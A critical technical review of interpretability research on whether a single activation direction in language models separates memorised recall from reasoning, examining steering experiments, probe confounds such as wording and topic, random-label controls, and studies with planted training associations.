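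The multiple-choice format cannot explain the whole difference between the reasoning and recall groups, because the MMLU-Pro questions in both groups use it. Language cannot explain it all either, because the reasoning group includes problems in many languages. A single academic subject is also unlikely to account for all of it.

The presence of numbers could still explain the results of all these tests. One of the German problems says that Andy plants 90 geraniums and 40 fewer petunias, and asks how many flowers he plants altogether. Its numerals are the same as they would be in English. One of the Chinese questions asks for the main sign that capitalism was emerging in China, and contains no numerals. The comparison across subjects has a similar weakness. History questions seldom score above 0.5 under the rubric unless they involve numbers, so those on the reasoning side are probably the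 ones that do.

Hong and colleagues report no results for reasoning questions without numbers or recall questions with them. Logic puzzles could serve as the former, and questions about dates, atomic numbers or city populations as the latter. If the puzzles fell on the reasoning side and the recall questions on the recall side, numerals could not explain the direction. If the results were reversed, the direction would have little to do with reasoning. The concern goes beyond numerals, since Nabi found that a classifier using only the words of the questions did nearly as well as one using activations.

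Their last piece of evidence comes from coding problems, which they expected to require both memory and reasoning. In LLaMA3-8B and Mistral-7B, problems from two coding collections, MBPP and HumanEval, did lie near the boundary. The prediction concerned questions outside the original groups, and it could have failed. But coding problems differ from both sums and trivia questions in many ways, and a direction for numerals or calculation might also place them in between. A sharper test would compare coding problems that mostly require remembering a library function with coding problems that require devising an algorithm.

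### The steering results

If the direction only reflected the kind of question, pushing activations along it might have no useful effect. Hong and colleagues steered the base models with a positive α for the three reasoning datasets and a negative α for the three recall datasets. For each dataset, they tried values of α in steps of 0.05, kept the one that did best on the validation questions, and measured accuracy on the test questions. The prompt included five example questions for the multiple-choice datasets, eight for maths and none for PopQA, and the model could write up to 200 tokens.

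The table gives each base model's accuracy in per cent, before and after steering:

| Model | MMLU-Pro-R | GSM8K | MGSM | MMLU-Pro-M | PopQA | C-Eval-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5 | 49.0 → 53.1 | 28.5 → 34.6 | 41.1 → 48.3 | 33.4 → 35.6 | 45.2 → 47.4 |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 52.1 → 52.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 38.2 → 44.0 |
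| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5 | 11.5 → 12.3 | 10.1 → 11.3 | 19.4 → 25.0 | 19.2 → 20.1 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and stayed the same in two. The largest gain was 15.5 percentage points, for Gemma2-9B on MMLU-Pro-R. The median gain was 2.2 points, and nine of the gains were between 0.8 and 1.6 points. Hong and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether gains that small are noise.

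The gains were also small on the benchmarks where the hypothesis most naturally predicts large ones. Accuracy rose by only about 2 points on average on GSM8K and MGSM, which consist entirely of problems that have to be worked out, and by 1.3 points on PopQA, the purest test of recall. It rose by nearly 8 points on each half of MMLU-Pro, although the two halves were steered in opposite directions.

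One possible reason is answer format. A base model may answer a ten-option question correctly but in a form the scoring program can't read, or may reach its 200-token limit before answering. OLMo2-7B scored 11.3% on MMLU-Pro-R without steering, which is about chance, so steering might have raised its score by making more of its answers readable. Scores on C-Eval-H, which is also multiple-choice, rose less, by 2.7 points on average, so format doesn't obviously explain everything. Counting the unreadable and unfinished answers before and after steering would show how much format matters.

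In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering on arithmetic problems changed the length of the model's output and how often a program could parse its expressions, but there was no common sign of better reasoning. Steering also did not consistently improve the final answers.

### Pushes of different sizes

The curves of accuracy against α are stronger evidence than the table because they also show the effect of steering in the direction that the hypothesis predicts will reduce accuracy. Hong and colleagues varied α from −0.10 to 0.15 on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro-M and GSM-Symbolic. GSM-Symbolic contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with the numbers and other details changed.

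As α rose above zero, all four models did better on GSM8K and GSM-Symbolic. As it fell below zero, they did better on MMLU-Pro-M and worse on GSM-Symbolic. These opposite effects are the study's best evidence that the direction affects something related to the difference between the two groups, because a general disturbance of the model would not obviously help one kind of question and hurt another, then do the reverse when the sign changed.

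The direction may still represent something other than the choice between recall and reasoning, such as calculation. A calculation direction would produce the same pattern if steering towards it made the model more careful with arithmetic and steering away from it stopped the model from calculating on law or biology questions that didn't need it.

The steering shifts were also small. As the formula is written, an α of 0.10 moves each activation by one tenth of the distance between the average activations for recall and reasoning questions, which is far too little to move a typical question's activation from one group to the other. That such a small shift changes some answers fits a gradual change in the balance between processes better than a switch between modes.

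Negative pushes affected accuracy less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, and at −0.05, accuracy on GSM8K rose slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and could answer it from memory, but had to work out the altered problems in GSM-Symbolic. This would explain why pushing the models towards recall did more harm to accuracy on GSM-Symbolic.

Another possible explanation is that the altered problems are harder for these models, so any disturbance hurts performance on them more. The small gain at −0.05 could be noise. It also means that pushing in either direction improved GSM8K performance slightly, so the GSM8K gains in the table are weaker evidence. The researchers don't report whether models pushed towards memory gave the original answers to altered problems, which would be better evidence of recall. For OLMo2, they could also have searched the public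 training data for GSM8K problems.

The evidence from positive steering is also inconclusive. If steering replaced recall with reasoning, accuracy on the altered problems should move closer to accuracy on the originals. Hong and colleagues emphasise that both rose, and take the rise on GSM-Symbolic as a sign of reasoning that generalises. But an equal rise on both could just as well come from better arithmetic or fewer unfinished answers.

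### The missing comparisons

The researchers chose the sign of each push according to whether the dataset was known to test reasoning or recall. This is a reasonable way to test a hypothesis, since it fixes in advance which way the results on each dataset should move. But because the questions had already been sorted, the results don't show that the model chooses the right process for a question.

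Tuning α on separate validation questions prevents the crudest form of cherry-picking, but it makes improvement more likely with almost any direction that has some effect, because trying several strengths and keeping the best will usually turn up one that helps a little or at least does no harm. The lack of any drop in the table is therefore less impressive than it looks. The proper comparison is with a matched random control tuned the same way on the same questions.

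Hong and colleagues report no random-direction control in either the preprint or the published version. This control lets readers tell how much of an effect comes from the chosen direction, since a random direction can also have sizeable effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model as it wrote stories and found that a random direction lowered the feature under study, labelled "social", by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at another. Compared with the random direction, the chosen one raised the feature by 23.7 points or lowered it by 17.8 at the first strength, and raised it by 33.9 or lowered it by 24.9 at the second.

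Only three of the 24 gains in the table are larger than 7.8 points, so the size of a gain alone is not enough to attribute it to the direction. A random direction would not necessarily have matched the other 21 gains, because the two studies measure different things and steering in a random direction seems more likely to spoil correct answers than to produce them.

Neither version compares steering with prompting, the usual way to change how a model approaches a question. A prompt could tell the model to work through the problem step by step, or to answer at once from memory. If such prompts produced the same gains, steering would offer no practical advantage, although it might still reveal something about the model's internals. If prompting and steering changed the model's answers in the same way, that would support the researchers' interpretation.

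The results also include no ablation experiments. Hong and colleagues define ablation, but all the steering experiments they report use addition. The title's claim that a direction "mediates" the interplay implies that the model depends on that direction, and removing it would test this more directly than adding more of it. If the model could still solve new problems without the direction, that ability would have to come from something else.

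They acknowledge other limits. The models are small, most of the problems have short answers, and it is unclear whether the direction matters when a model writes out a long chain of thought. They also leave open whether the direction is related to counterfactual memorisation.

### The 184 wrong answers

For the final experiment, Hong and colleagues collected MMLU-Pro questions that GPT-4o had labelled as recall but whose activations lay on the reasoning side, and the reverse. They kept the 184 that LLaMA3-8B answered incorrectly, then pushed each question's activation towards the side that matched its label. Accuracy rose from 0 to 0.21, or about 39 correct answers.

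Accuracy on these questions could only go up, because the researchers had kept only questions the model got wrong. Guessing at random would give about 18 correct answers among all ten options, or about 20 among the nine the model had not already chosen. The steered model's 39 correct answers are well above both, so it was not merely guessing.

But random guessing is a weak baseline for a model that gets 41% of MMLU-Pro-M right without help. When such a model is unsure between two options and picks the wrong one, the other is correct more often than chance would suggest. Any intervention that makes it switch could then correct a fair number of answers. Here too, a more useful comparison would be steering with a random direction, or asking the model again with some randomness in its answers.

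The selection also hides any harm from steering. The researchers left out the questions that had a mismatched label and a correct answer, and steering may have spoiled some of those answers. Suppose the model got 41% of all the mismatched questions right. Then there would be about 128 correct answers alongside the 184 wrong ones, and spoiling 39 of them, or 30%, would cancel the gain. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* found this kind of harm on 512 test problems. Steering corrected some answers and spoiled others, and steering at more positions mainly increased the number it spoiled. LLaMA3-8B's gain of 7.2 points on the whole of MMLU-Pro-M is better evidence than the jump from 0 to 0.21, because it counts both kinds of change.

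Hong and colleagues print two of the corrected answers, both to questions that were labeled as recall but had activations on the reasoning side. The first question is about the speed of data transmission in a 4G network. The model answered 10 gigabits per second before steering and 100 megabits to 1 gigabit per second afterwards. Both answers look like recalled facts, though only the second is correct. The researchers attribute the original error to shallow recall, so the correction does not show a change from reasoning to recall.

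The second question is how fast a sound wave of frequency 4f travels if one of frequency f travels at speed v. Before steering, the model correctly noted that the wavelength shrinks to a quarter and that speed is frequency times wavelength, but it concluded that the speed is v/4. After steering, it stated that the speed of sound in air does not depend on frequency and answered v. Hong and colleagues classify the first answer as overthinking, but its reasoning was correct up to the last step. Multiplying four times the frequency by a quarter of the wavelength gives 4f × λ/4 = fλ = v. The model could have reached the right answer by finishing the calculation, so the question did not require recall instead of reasoning.

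This is the study's clearest example of a model appearing to change its approach, since it went from working with a formula to stating a known fact. It is only one example, which the researchers picked. Both printed questions also contain a numeral, the 4 in "4-G" and "4f", and we would expect questions with numerals to fall on the reasoning side if the direction responds to numbers.

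## Whether a probe reads the way of answering or the kind of question

A probe can separate reasoning questions from recall questions perfectly without detecting anything about how the model answers them. If every reasoning question is a maths problem and every recall question is about a film, a politician or a city, a probe that only detects maths will get every label right. Braun (2026) writes in *Excess Separability* that a probe trained on two sets of items "will use anything that separates them".

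### How much the wording gives away

The clearest warnings come from a related problem, determining whether a text was in a model's training data. Researchers collect texts that were probably in the training data and texts that probably weren't, then look for a score that separates them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested classifiers that had no access to the model, including one that used only the words in each text, and they did well on several standard test sets. In some of these sets, the training texts were older than the others, so the two groups differed in topic and style.

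*Leak It* (2026) repeated the test on two collections. A word classifier reached an AUROC of 0.970 on WikiMIA, where the two groups come from different periods, and 0.646 on MIMIR, where both groups come from the same distribution. The classifier did not use the language model, so the difference comes entirely from how researchers assembled the texts.

Removing the most obvious difference between two groups may leave many others. *SoK* (2024) cut the first and last 10% of each Gutenberg book to remove template text, and the AUROC of a word classifier fell only from 0.97 to 0.89. The remaining clues included old formatting and offensive words, both rarer in books released online later.

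### A test on questions of similar length

Nabi had this problem with question length. The first contrast set consisted of problems from MATH-500, a collection of maths problems, and trivia questions from PopQA. A classifier given only the number of tokens in each question separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing each maths problem with a trivia question of nearly the same length removed the difference in length but left only 20 questions.

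Nabi then enlarged the pool, adding GSM8K to the reasoning group and TriviaQA, another trivia collection, to the recall group. Without duplicates, the pool held 97,477 questions. Nabi drew 200 from each group, matching the groups by question length in bins 10 tokens wide. Nabi used Qwen3-0.6B as the model and scored each classifier with five-fold cross-validation.

| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
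|---|---|---|
| Length of the question | 64.8% | 0.66 |
| Words in the question | 96.0% | 0.991 |
| Mean-difference direction, layer 18 | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Full probe on all 1,024 numbers, layer 12 | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Full probe trained on shuffled labels | 48.75% | 0.48 |

The word classifier uses TF-IDF, which gives a word more weight the more often it appears in a question and the rarer it is in the other questions. It ignores word order and has no access to the model.

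Matching removed most of the difference in length but little of the difference in vocabulary. Every reasoning question in the set is still a maths problem and every recall question is trivia, so topic and label coincide completely. Nabi acknowledges this and claims only that one direction separates "the studied task groups".

Nabi also argues that the activations contain more information about the label than the words do, because the mean-difference direction misclassified one question, compared with 16 for the word classifier. That gap may be real, but better recognition of topics could produce it. The word classifier was trained on 320 questions at a time, and it could not use a word such as "hypotenuse" if none of them contained it. The language model's training data probably contained the word many times, and the model may represent it much as it represents other maths words.

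A statistical bias could also inflate the gap. Braun ran simulations in which two groups differed only on the surface, and gave the surface classifier more and more features. Its accuracy fell from 0.652 with 96 features to 0.570 with 1,200, because it is harder to estimate more weights from the same number of examples. As a result, a test based on how far the probe beat the surface classifier went from giving false alarms in 3% of runs to 98.8%. A word classifier usually has a weight for every word in its vocabulary, so the comparison in Qwen3-0.6B could have the same bias.

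The word classifier misclassified at least 15 questions that the mean-difference direction classified correctly. These are the most informative questions in the set, and it would help to see them. If they are maths problems written in everyday language, that would suggest that the activations contain a better topic detector than the word classifier. Topic detection would be a less plausible explanation if they are trivia questions full of numbers and mathematical terms.

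The results from the first layer also favour a surface explanation. The mean-difference direction already had an AUROC of about 0.992 there, almost the same as the word classifier. At that point, attention has moved information from earlier tokens to the last one only once, and that information was only about individual tokens, so the activation can contain little more than a weighted mix of the words in the prompt. Nabi likewise suggests that the early layers reflect vocabulary and format.

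Later layers could still add information about how the model will answer, but this contrast set could hardly reveal it, because the AUROC could rise by only 0.008 after the first layer. Nabi is an independent researcher working alone, and the experiment covers only one model, which is small for this field. The exact figures are tentative until someone repeats the experiment.

### What random labels can rule out

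The score of 0.48 on shuffled labels is not evidence against a confound. Random-label controls became popular after Hewitt and Liang (2019) used them in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* to check how much of a probe's accuracy came from the probe itself rather than from the model's representations.

They studied ELMo, an earlier language model, with probes that predicted each word's part of speech from its activation. A probe could do well by memorising that "cat" is usually a noun, even if the activation contained no grammatical information beyond the identity of the word. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang designed a control task. They gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising the arbitrary tag that goes with it. Selectivity is the difference between the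 two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was much better at memorising arbitrary tags, so its high score on the real task was weaker evidence about ELMo.

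However, control task results depend on the representation as well as the probe. The same linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 on ELMo's first layer and 31.4 on its second, probably because words are easier to identify in the first. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

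Nabi's control is weaker than a control task. Shuffling the labels question by question leaves no rule to learn, so even a powerful probe should score about 0.5 on questions it has not seen. Braun recommends random labels as a check for leaks, which let information about the test labels reach the probe during training. The control's score of 0.48 is good evidence that there was no such leak.

High selectivity is no evidence against a topic confound, because shuffling the labels breaks their link to topic as well as to reasoning. A perfect maths detector would score 1.00 with the real labels and about 0.5 with the shuffled ones, which is the pattern in the table. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far when it treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations contain the property under study, since they may contain only something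 that usually accompanies it.

A better control shuffles labels only among examples with the same value of the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a written chain of thought help a model when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. A probe that detects only position should do as well on these labels as on the real ones. The probes did better on the real labels in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

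The equivalent control for Nabi's questions, shuffling the labels within each source collection, would change nothing because every GSM8K problem is labeled "reasoning" and every PopQA question is labeled "recall". The control probe would also score 1.00, so the selectivity would be zero. No statistical correction can separate topic from reasoning when the two always vary together in the contrast set.

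Changing the probe's input may help in less extreme cases. The classifier in *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) uses only the changes in activations from one layer to the next, and the paper reports that this reduces reliance on wording. But those changes still depend on the words in the prompt, so they would probably also differ between maths problems and trivia.

### Why matching the full probe does not show one dimension

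Nabi argues that if the distinction were spread over several directions, such as length, topic and format, a full probe could combine them and score higher than any single direction. The mean-difference direction and the full probe both scored 1.00, which Nabi takes as evidence that one dimension is enough.

But a full linear probe also scores questions along a single direction. Its output depends on w·h + b, and neither adding b nor converting the sum to a probability changes the order of the questions. AUROC depends only on that order, so the full probe and its own weight direction must have the same AUROC at a given layer, whatever the data. Only the comparison with the mean-difference direction could have shown a difference.

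That comparison has another weakness. The mean-difference direction had already reached an AUROC of 1.00, the maximum, so the full probe could not score higher.

Even where there is room, a single direction can combine several unrelated properties. Suppose topic, numerals and sentence format lie on three perpendicular axes. On each axis the two groups' averages are 3 apart, and the scores within each group follow a bell curve with a variance of 1. Using one axis alone gives an AUROC of

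Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983

The mean-difference direction points equally along all three axes. The gap along it is √(3² + 3² + 3²), or about 5.20, and the variance is still 1, so the AUROC is

Φ(5.20/√2) ≈ 0.9999

With enough data, a full probe would learn the same direction and get the same score. One direction is enough to classify these questions, although they differ in three separate ways.

The perfect scores also don't identify a unique direction. Around layer 15 of Qwen3-0.6B, the mean-difference direction and the probe's weight direction were about 41 degrees apart (a cosine of about 0.75), yet both ordered the questions almost perfectly. A harder contrast set would show whether the full probe has any advantage. To find out whether the direction combines several properties, researchers would need to vary them one at a time. In the three-axis example, a maths question without numerals would fall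 between the groups.

### Recall and reasoning within one subject

Comparing questions from the same school subject removes the broadest topic difference. Ramdan claims that a single direction separates recall from reasoning within subjects such as physics and geography, with an AUROC of 0.996 to 1.000. The claim covers twelve models from five families, with 70 million to 30 billion parameters, a much wider range than Hong and colleagues studied. Ramdan also reports that this direction is nearly at right angles to a direction for correctness, which makes it less likely that it only tracks whether the model will answer correctly.

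These figures come from an abstract on Synapse Social, a research aggregator, and there is no sign of peer review. In the abstract, Ramdan does not explain how the questions were labeled or mention any baseline for length or vocabulary.

Those details matter because wording can reveal the label within a subject too. "How fast is a 2 kg ball moving after falling 10 metres?" contains quantities and units, while "Which particle carries the electromagnetic force?" contains neither. A word classifier could probably separate many such physics questions. The task would be even easier if the labels came from something like the GPT-4o rubric, which adds points for numbers.

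Ramdan's other result may be more informative, depending on what counts as a reasoning error. Among wrong answers to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam collection, the direction separated reasoning errors from factual errors with an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.951. If a reasoning error is any wrong answer to a reasoning question, this is the same contrast between kinds of question, restricted to those the model got wrong. The result would be evidence about how the model answers if someone examined each wrong answer to find out where it went wrong.

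Results from the smallest models could help decide between these readings. A model with 70 million parameters is unlikely to work out many physics problems. If the direction separates the questions as cleanly in a model that small as in a 30-billion-parameter model, it probably reflects what a question asks for rather than what the model does to answer it.

### Memorised and unmemorised versions of the same material

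A fairer test would use seen and unseen texts that don't differ in wording. *Probing Language Models for Pre-training Data Detection* (2024) trained a linear probe on activations to tell whether a text had been in a model's training data. According to Braun, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. Other researchers had deliberately trained models on part of a test collection, so the seen and unseen items came from the same dataset. On those models, the probe's AUROC was only 0.540 for items seen once and 0.519 for items seen twice.

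Braun also tested deliberately contaminated models and found no reliable trace of the contamination. One result looked significant at first (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 when Braun accounted for uncertainty in the correction for surface differences. That correction was so noisy that the test could easily have missed a real effect, and Braun leaves open whether models have a direction for familiar text.

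These results show that a probe can fall close to chance when wording no longer helps it. In the logic-puzzle study, where every question was the same kind of puzzle, activations also predicted the label only moderately well. The near-chance results don't disprove that a direction for recall exists, because a model may have seen a problem once or twice and still have to work out the answer.

*LogitTrace* (2025) notes that, for most models, researchers cannot check whether a given test question was in the training data. They can instead train a model on material chosen for it to memorise. In *Reason to Rote* (2025), models trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers memorised the incorrect ones but still solved new problems correctly. When such a model repeats an incorrect answer from its training data, researchers can label it as recall with much more confidence than they could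 an answer to an ordinary trivia question.

The researchers then looked for the correct answer in the activations. If it is there, the model may have worked out the problem even while reciting the wrong answer, so "recall" would describe only part of what it did. They had to make sure that the probe was not doing the arithmetic itself, because a linear probe that memorises which pairs of digits produce which result could get 50% of new problems right. So they also used the logit lens, which reads a prediction from an earlier layer without training a probe.

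### An experiment to separate the two readings

The most direct test would ask the same question of a model that has memorised the answer and one that has not. Researchers could write new problems that a model can solve and divide them at random into sets A and B. They would then train one copy of the model on the problems and answers in set A until it recited the answers, and train a second copy on set B in the same way. Braun regards random division before training as the only exact way to make seen and unseen items comparable.

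Next, the researchers would take a direction fitted on ordinary reasoning and recall questions and measure each problem's projection score in both copies. They should measure it at the last token of the prompt, before the model answers, because Braun warns that a probe with access to the answer might detect only that the model does better on problems it has trained on.

Training could also shift the scores of all problems in a copy, and one set could happen to contain problems that score higher. Both differences cancel in this comparison:

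D = ½[(s₁(A) − s₁(B)) + (s₂(B) − s₂(A))]

Here s₁(A) is the average score of set A in the first copy, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Suppose memorising a problem lowers its score by 2, set A scores 1 higher than set B for unrelated reasons, and every score in the second copy is 3 higher. If an unmemorised problem from set B scores 6 in the first copy, the averages are:

| | Set A | Set B |
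|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on A | 5 | 6 |
| Copy trained on B | 10 | 7 |

D is ½[(5 − 6) + (7 − 10)] = −2, which equals the effect of memorising. Nabi found that further training can also turn the direction, so the researchers should refit the direction in each copy on the original questions.

If D is clearly negative, the direction responds to something that changes when the model memorises a problem. If D is near zero even though both copies are reciting, the direction probably responds to the kind of question. The researchers could check for recitation by changing the numbers in a problem and seeing whether the copy still gives the original answer.

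A negative D could also mean that the direction detects familiar text. A third copy, trained on the problems without their answers, would test this. If its scores fall just as far, the direction is responding to familiarity rather than to a stored answer.

A less exact version needs no training. GSM1k contains new problems written to match GSM8K in human solve rate, number of steps and answer size. If a model has memorised many GSM8K problems, a direction for recall should place GSM8K problems closer to the recall side than GSM1k problems. The match is only approximate, so a word classifier should be run on the same comparison.

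Even when the question is the same, a probe may pick up differences in the text the model has read by the time the probe is applied. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared runs in which a model reached the right answer after sound reasoning with runs in which it did so despite errors the researchers had inserted. A linear probe on the final answers separated the two almost perfectly, but the paper raises the concern that the probe might detect the style of the corrupted reasoning rather than the model's correction of it.

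## Directions found from two different answers to nearly the same prompt

Nabi's maths problems and trivia questions used such different vocabulary that a word classifier could tell them apart. An answer contrast avoids this problem by comparing activations from prompts where the model gave a memorised answer with activations from near-copies of those prompts where it worked the answer out. The two groups of prompts match in subject, length and numerals, so none of these can explain a difference between the average activations.

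The answers still differ, which can introduce a new confound because the activation at the last token of the prompt contains information about the answer the model is about to give. If the memorised answers all begin with a letter and the others with a digit, the mean difference will partly distinguish letters from digits.

Answer contrasts are also somewhat unrealistic. In ordinary use, a memorised answer and a worked-out answer are often the same, as with 7 × 8. To make them differ, researchers have to plant odd associations during training or put false statements in the prompt.

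### Planted colours and planted codes

Huang and colleagues planted associations in the training data and counted an answer as memorised only if it repeated something from training that was wrong for the current prompt. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small, older model, from scratch. They also fine-tuned LLaMA 3.2-3B with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

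In the first task, the model reads a list of statements about people, animals and colours. In one example, Rose is an eagle, Rose is crimson and Vicky is an eagle. Five more statements are about other people, and the model has to say what colour Vicky is. Rose is the only other eagle, so the answer is crimson. But Vicky might always have been red in training. Huang and colleagues count "crimson" as generalisation and "red" as memorisation.

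The paper's main text describes one fixed colour for each name, but the supplement gives each name five of the 24 colours. If any of the five counts as a memorised answer, a model that named colours at random would appear to be memorising about a fifth of the time.

The second task is adding four numbers between 1 and 999. Huang and colleagues chose ten pairs of numbers, such as 91 and 497, and gave each pair a made-up code. Whenever a pair appeared as the third and fourth numbers in training, the target answer was the code instead of the sum. These exceptions made up 1% of the training examples. At test time, the pair appeared with two new numbers, as in 21 + 285 + 91 + 497. Answering with the code counted as memorisation, and answering with the sum, 894, counted as generalisation.

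These labels are debatable. The training examples follow a consistent rule, which is to add the numbers unless a planted pair comes last. A model that gives the code when the first two numbers are new has generalised that rule correctly, and one that gives the sum has failed to learn the exception. Huang and colleagues accept that, in their steering tests, neither answer is objectively right.

They stopped training while both behaviours were still common. On the colour test prompts, the model generalised 55% of the time and memorised 28% of the time. On the sums, it generalised 38% of the time and memorised 62%.

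### From paired prompts to a shift

To find pairs, the researchers reordered parts of each prompt without changing the correct answer. They shuffled the statements about people and colours, and swapped the first two numbers in the sums, so that 21 + 285 + 91 + 497 became 285 + 21 + 91 + 497. They kept the cases where the model memorised on one version and generalised on the other. This gave 80,000 pairs for each of the two GPT-2 models, and 13,000 colour pairs and 6,500 sum pairs for LLaMA.

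Both prompts in a pair contain the same words, so a classifier that ignores word order would have an AUROC of 0.5. Word order could still differ between the groups. For example, if a model finds "crimson" more easily when the statements about Rose come last, those statements will tend to come later in the generalisation group.

The answers are a bigger problem, at least for the sums, because the model is about to produce a code for one group of prompts and a number for the other. The difference is even larger in GPT-2, which the researchers trained to write out the steps of each addition. A direction found from these pairs could represent the format of the upcoming answer. The colour task has less of this problem because both answers are colours.

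Huang and colleagues then calculated a difference for each neuron, by which they mean a single number in a layer's vector:

dᵢ = average of (hᵢ when generalising − hᵢ when memorising)

They call this the neuron-wise mean difference. The values for all the neurons in a layer together make up that layer's mean-difference direction.

To steer the model, they ranked neurons by how strongly each one's value correlated with the behaviour and changed only those at the top of the ranking:

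hᵢ′ = hᵢ + α · sign(ρᵢ) · |dᵢ|

Here ρᵢ is the correlation between neuron i and the target behaviour. Suppose a neuron's activation averages 0.2 when the model generalises and 0.5 when it memorises. Then dᵢ is −0.3 and ρᵢ is negative, so steering towards generalisation with α = 2 lowers the activation by 0.6.

When a label has only two values, its correlation with a neuron's activation has the same sign as the difference between the neuron's average activations for those values. For a push towards generalisation, the rule therefore reduces to hᵢ + αdᵢ, which is ordinary steering by addition with the entries for all unselected neurons set to zero. The results are thus as much evidence about directions as about specialised neurons. Huang and colleagues steered at every layer, using a different set of differences in each, whereas Hong and colleagues steered at one layer.

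They also trained classifiers to predict the behaviour from each layer's activations, and accuracy was higher in deeper layers. These classifiers were neural networks with two hidden layers, each twice as wide as the model's activation vector, so they could learn patterns that a linear probe can't. For instance, if memorisation went with either very high or very low values of one neuron, the network could learn this, but a linear probe on that neuron could not. High accuracy therefore shows that the activations contain information about the behaviour, but evidence that the information lies along a direction has to come from the steering results.

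### How often the answers switched

For each test, Huang and colleagues took prompts on which the model showed one behaviour and pushed it towards the other. "Neither" means that the steered answer fitted neither behaviour:

| Model | Task | Pushed towards | Switched | Unchanged | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Colours | Generalisation | 83.7% | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| GPT-2 | Colours | Memorisation | 35.8% | 33.8% | 30.4% |
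| GPT-2 | Sums | Generalisation | 70.3% | 28.1% | 1.6% |
| GPT-2 | Sums | Memorisation | 67.6% | 14.7% | 17.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | Generalisation | 65.9% | 19.5% | 14.6% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Colours | Memorisation | 50.9% | 19.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Sums | Generalisation | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| LLaMA 3.2-3B | Sums | Memorisation | 66.7% | 0% | 33.3% |

The researchers used the same shift for every prompt in a task, but the correct colour or sum changes from prompt to prompt. The shift therefore can't contain the answer, and the model has to find it. The example about Vicky mentions four colours, so choosing one at random would be right a quarter of the time, far below GPT-2's 83.7%. This is better evidence of a change in how the model answers than anything Hong and colleagues report, because the shift turned a wrong memorised answer into the specific answer that the prompt supports.

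A simpler possible explanation for the sums is that the shift only stops the model from producing a code. The model would then add the numbers, as it had learned to do from 99% of its training examples.

Some of the switching may also come from disturbing the model. The researchers tested only prompts on which the model had started with the other behaviour, so the switching rate could only rise from zero, as with the 184 wrong answers in the study by Hong and colleagues. These models are also easy to disturb, since reordering the statements sometimes changes the answer. If a disturbance made the model answer afresh, with each behaviour as common as it was across all the test prompts, 55% of memorised answers on the colours would switch to generalisation and 28% of generalised answers would switch to memorisation. On the sums, the rates would be 38% and 62%.

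LLaMA's 92.3% on the sums is far above the 38% that this disturbance would produce, and GPT-2's 83.7% on the colours is well above its baseline of 55%. Steering towards memorisation on the sums gave 66.7% and 67.6%, barely above the baseline of 62%. These baselines are probably too high, because some prompts will produce the same behaviour regardless of wording.

Huang and colleagues conclude from the table that generalisation is easier to induce than memorisation. On the colours, generalisation was already about twice as common as memorisation, which could explain the difference. On the sums, memorisation was more common, but LLaMA still switched more readily to generalisation. GPT-2 switched in both directions at almost the same rate.

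The LLaMA samples also appear to be small. The paper does not give the number of prompts in each steering test, but 92.3% and 7.7% match 12 and 1 out of 13, and the three colour figures of 65.9%, 19.5% and 14.6% match 27, 8 and 6 out of 41. If the colour test used 41 prompts, the 95% confidence interval around 65.9% is roughly 51% to 78%, which includes the 55% expected from answering afresh.

### Retrained adapters and neurons from the other task

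Huang and colleagues next checked whether the neurons were specific to one training run. They trained a new LLaMA adapter on the same data with a different random seed, then steered it with the neurons and differences from the original. They also used the neurons from the sums to steer the colour task, and the reverse. The table compares these results with the original ones and with how common each behaviour was before steering:

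| Task steered | Source of the neurons | Switched to generalisation | Switched to memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | Same adapter | 65.9% | 50.9% |
| Colours | Earlier adapter, same task | 62.5% | 54.8% |
| Colours | Sums | 65.9% | 22.8% |
| Colours | No steering, all test prompts | 55% | 28% |
| Sums | Same adapter | 92.3% | 66.7% |
| Sums | Earlier adapter, same task | 77.1% | 57.4% |
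| Sums | Colours | 15.4% | 9.3% |
| Sums | No steering, all test prompts | 38% | 62% |

Steering worked nearly as well on the retrained adapter for the colours and somewhat less well for the sums. This is good evidence that the effect does not depend on chance details of one training run. But both adapters use the same frozen model and learned the same planted associations, so this is an easier test than transferring the directions to new material or another model.

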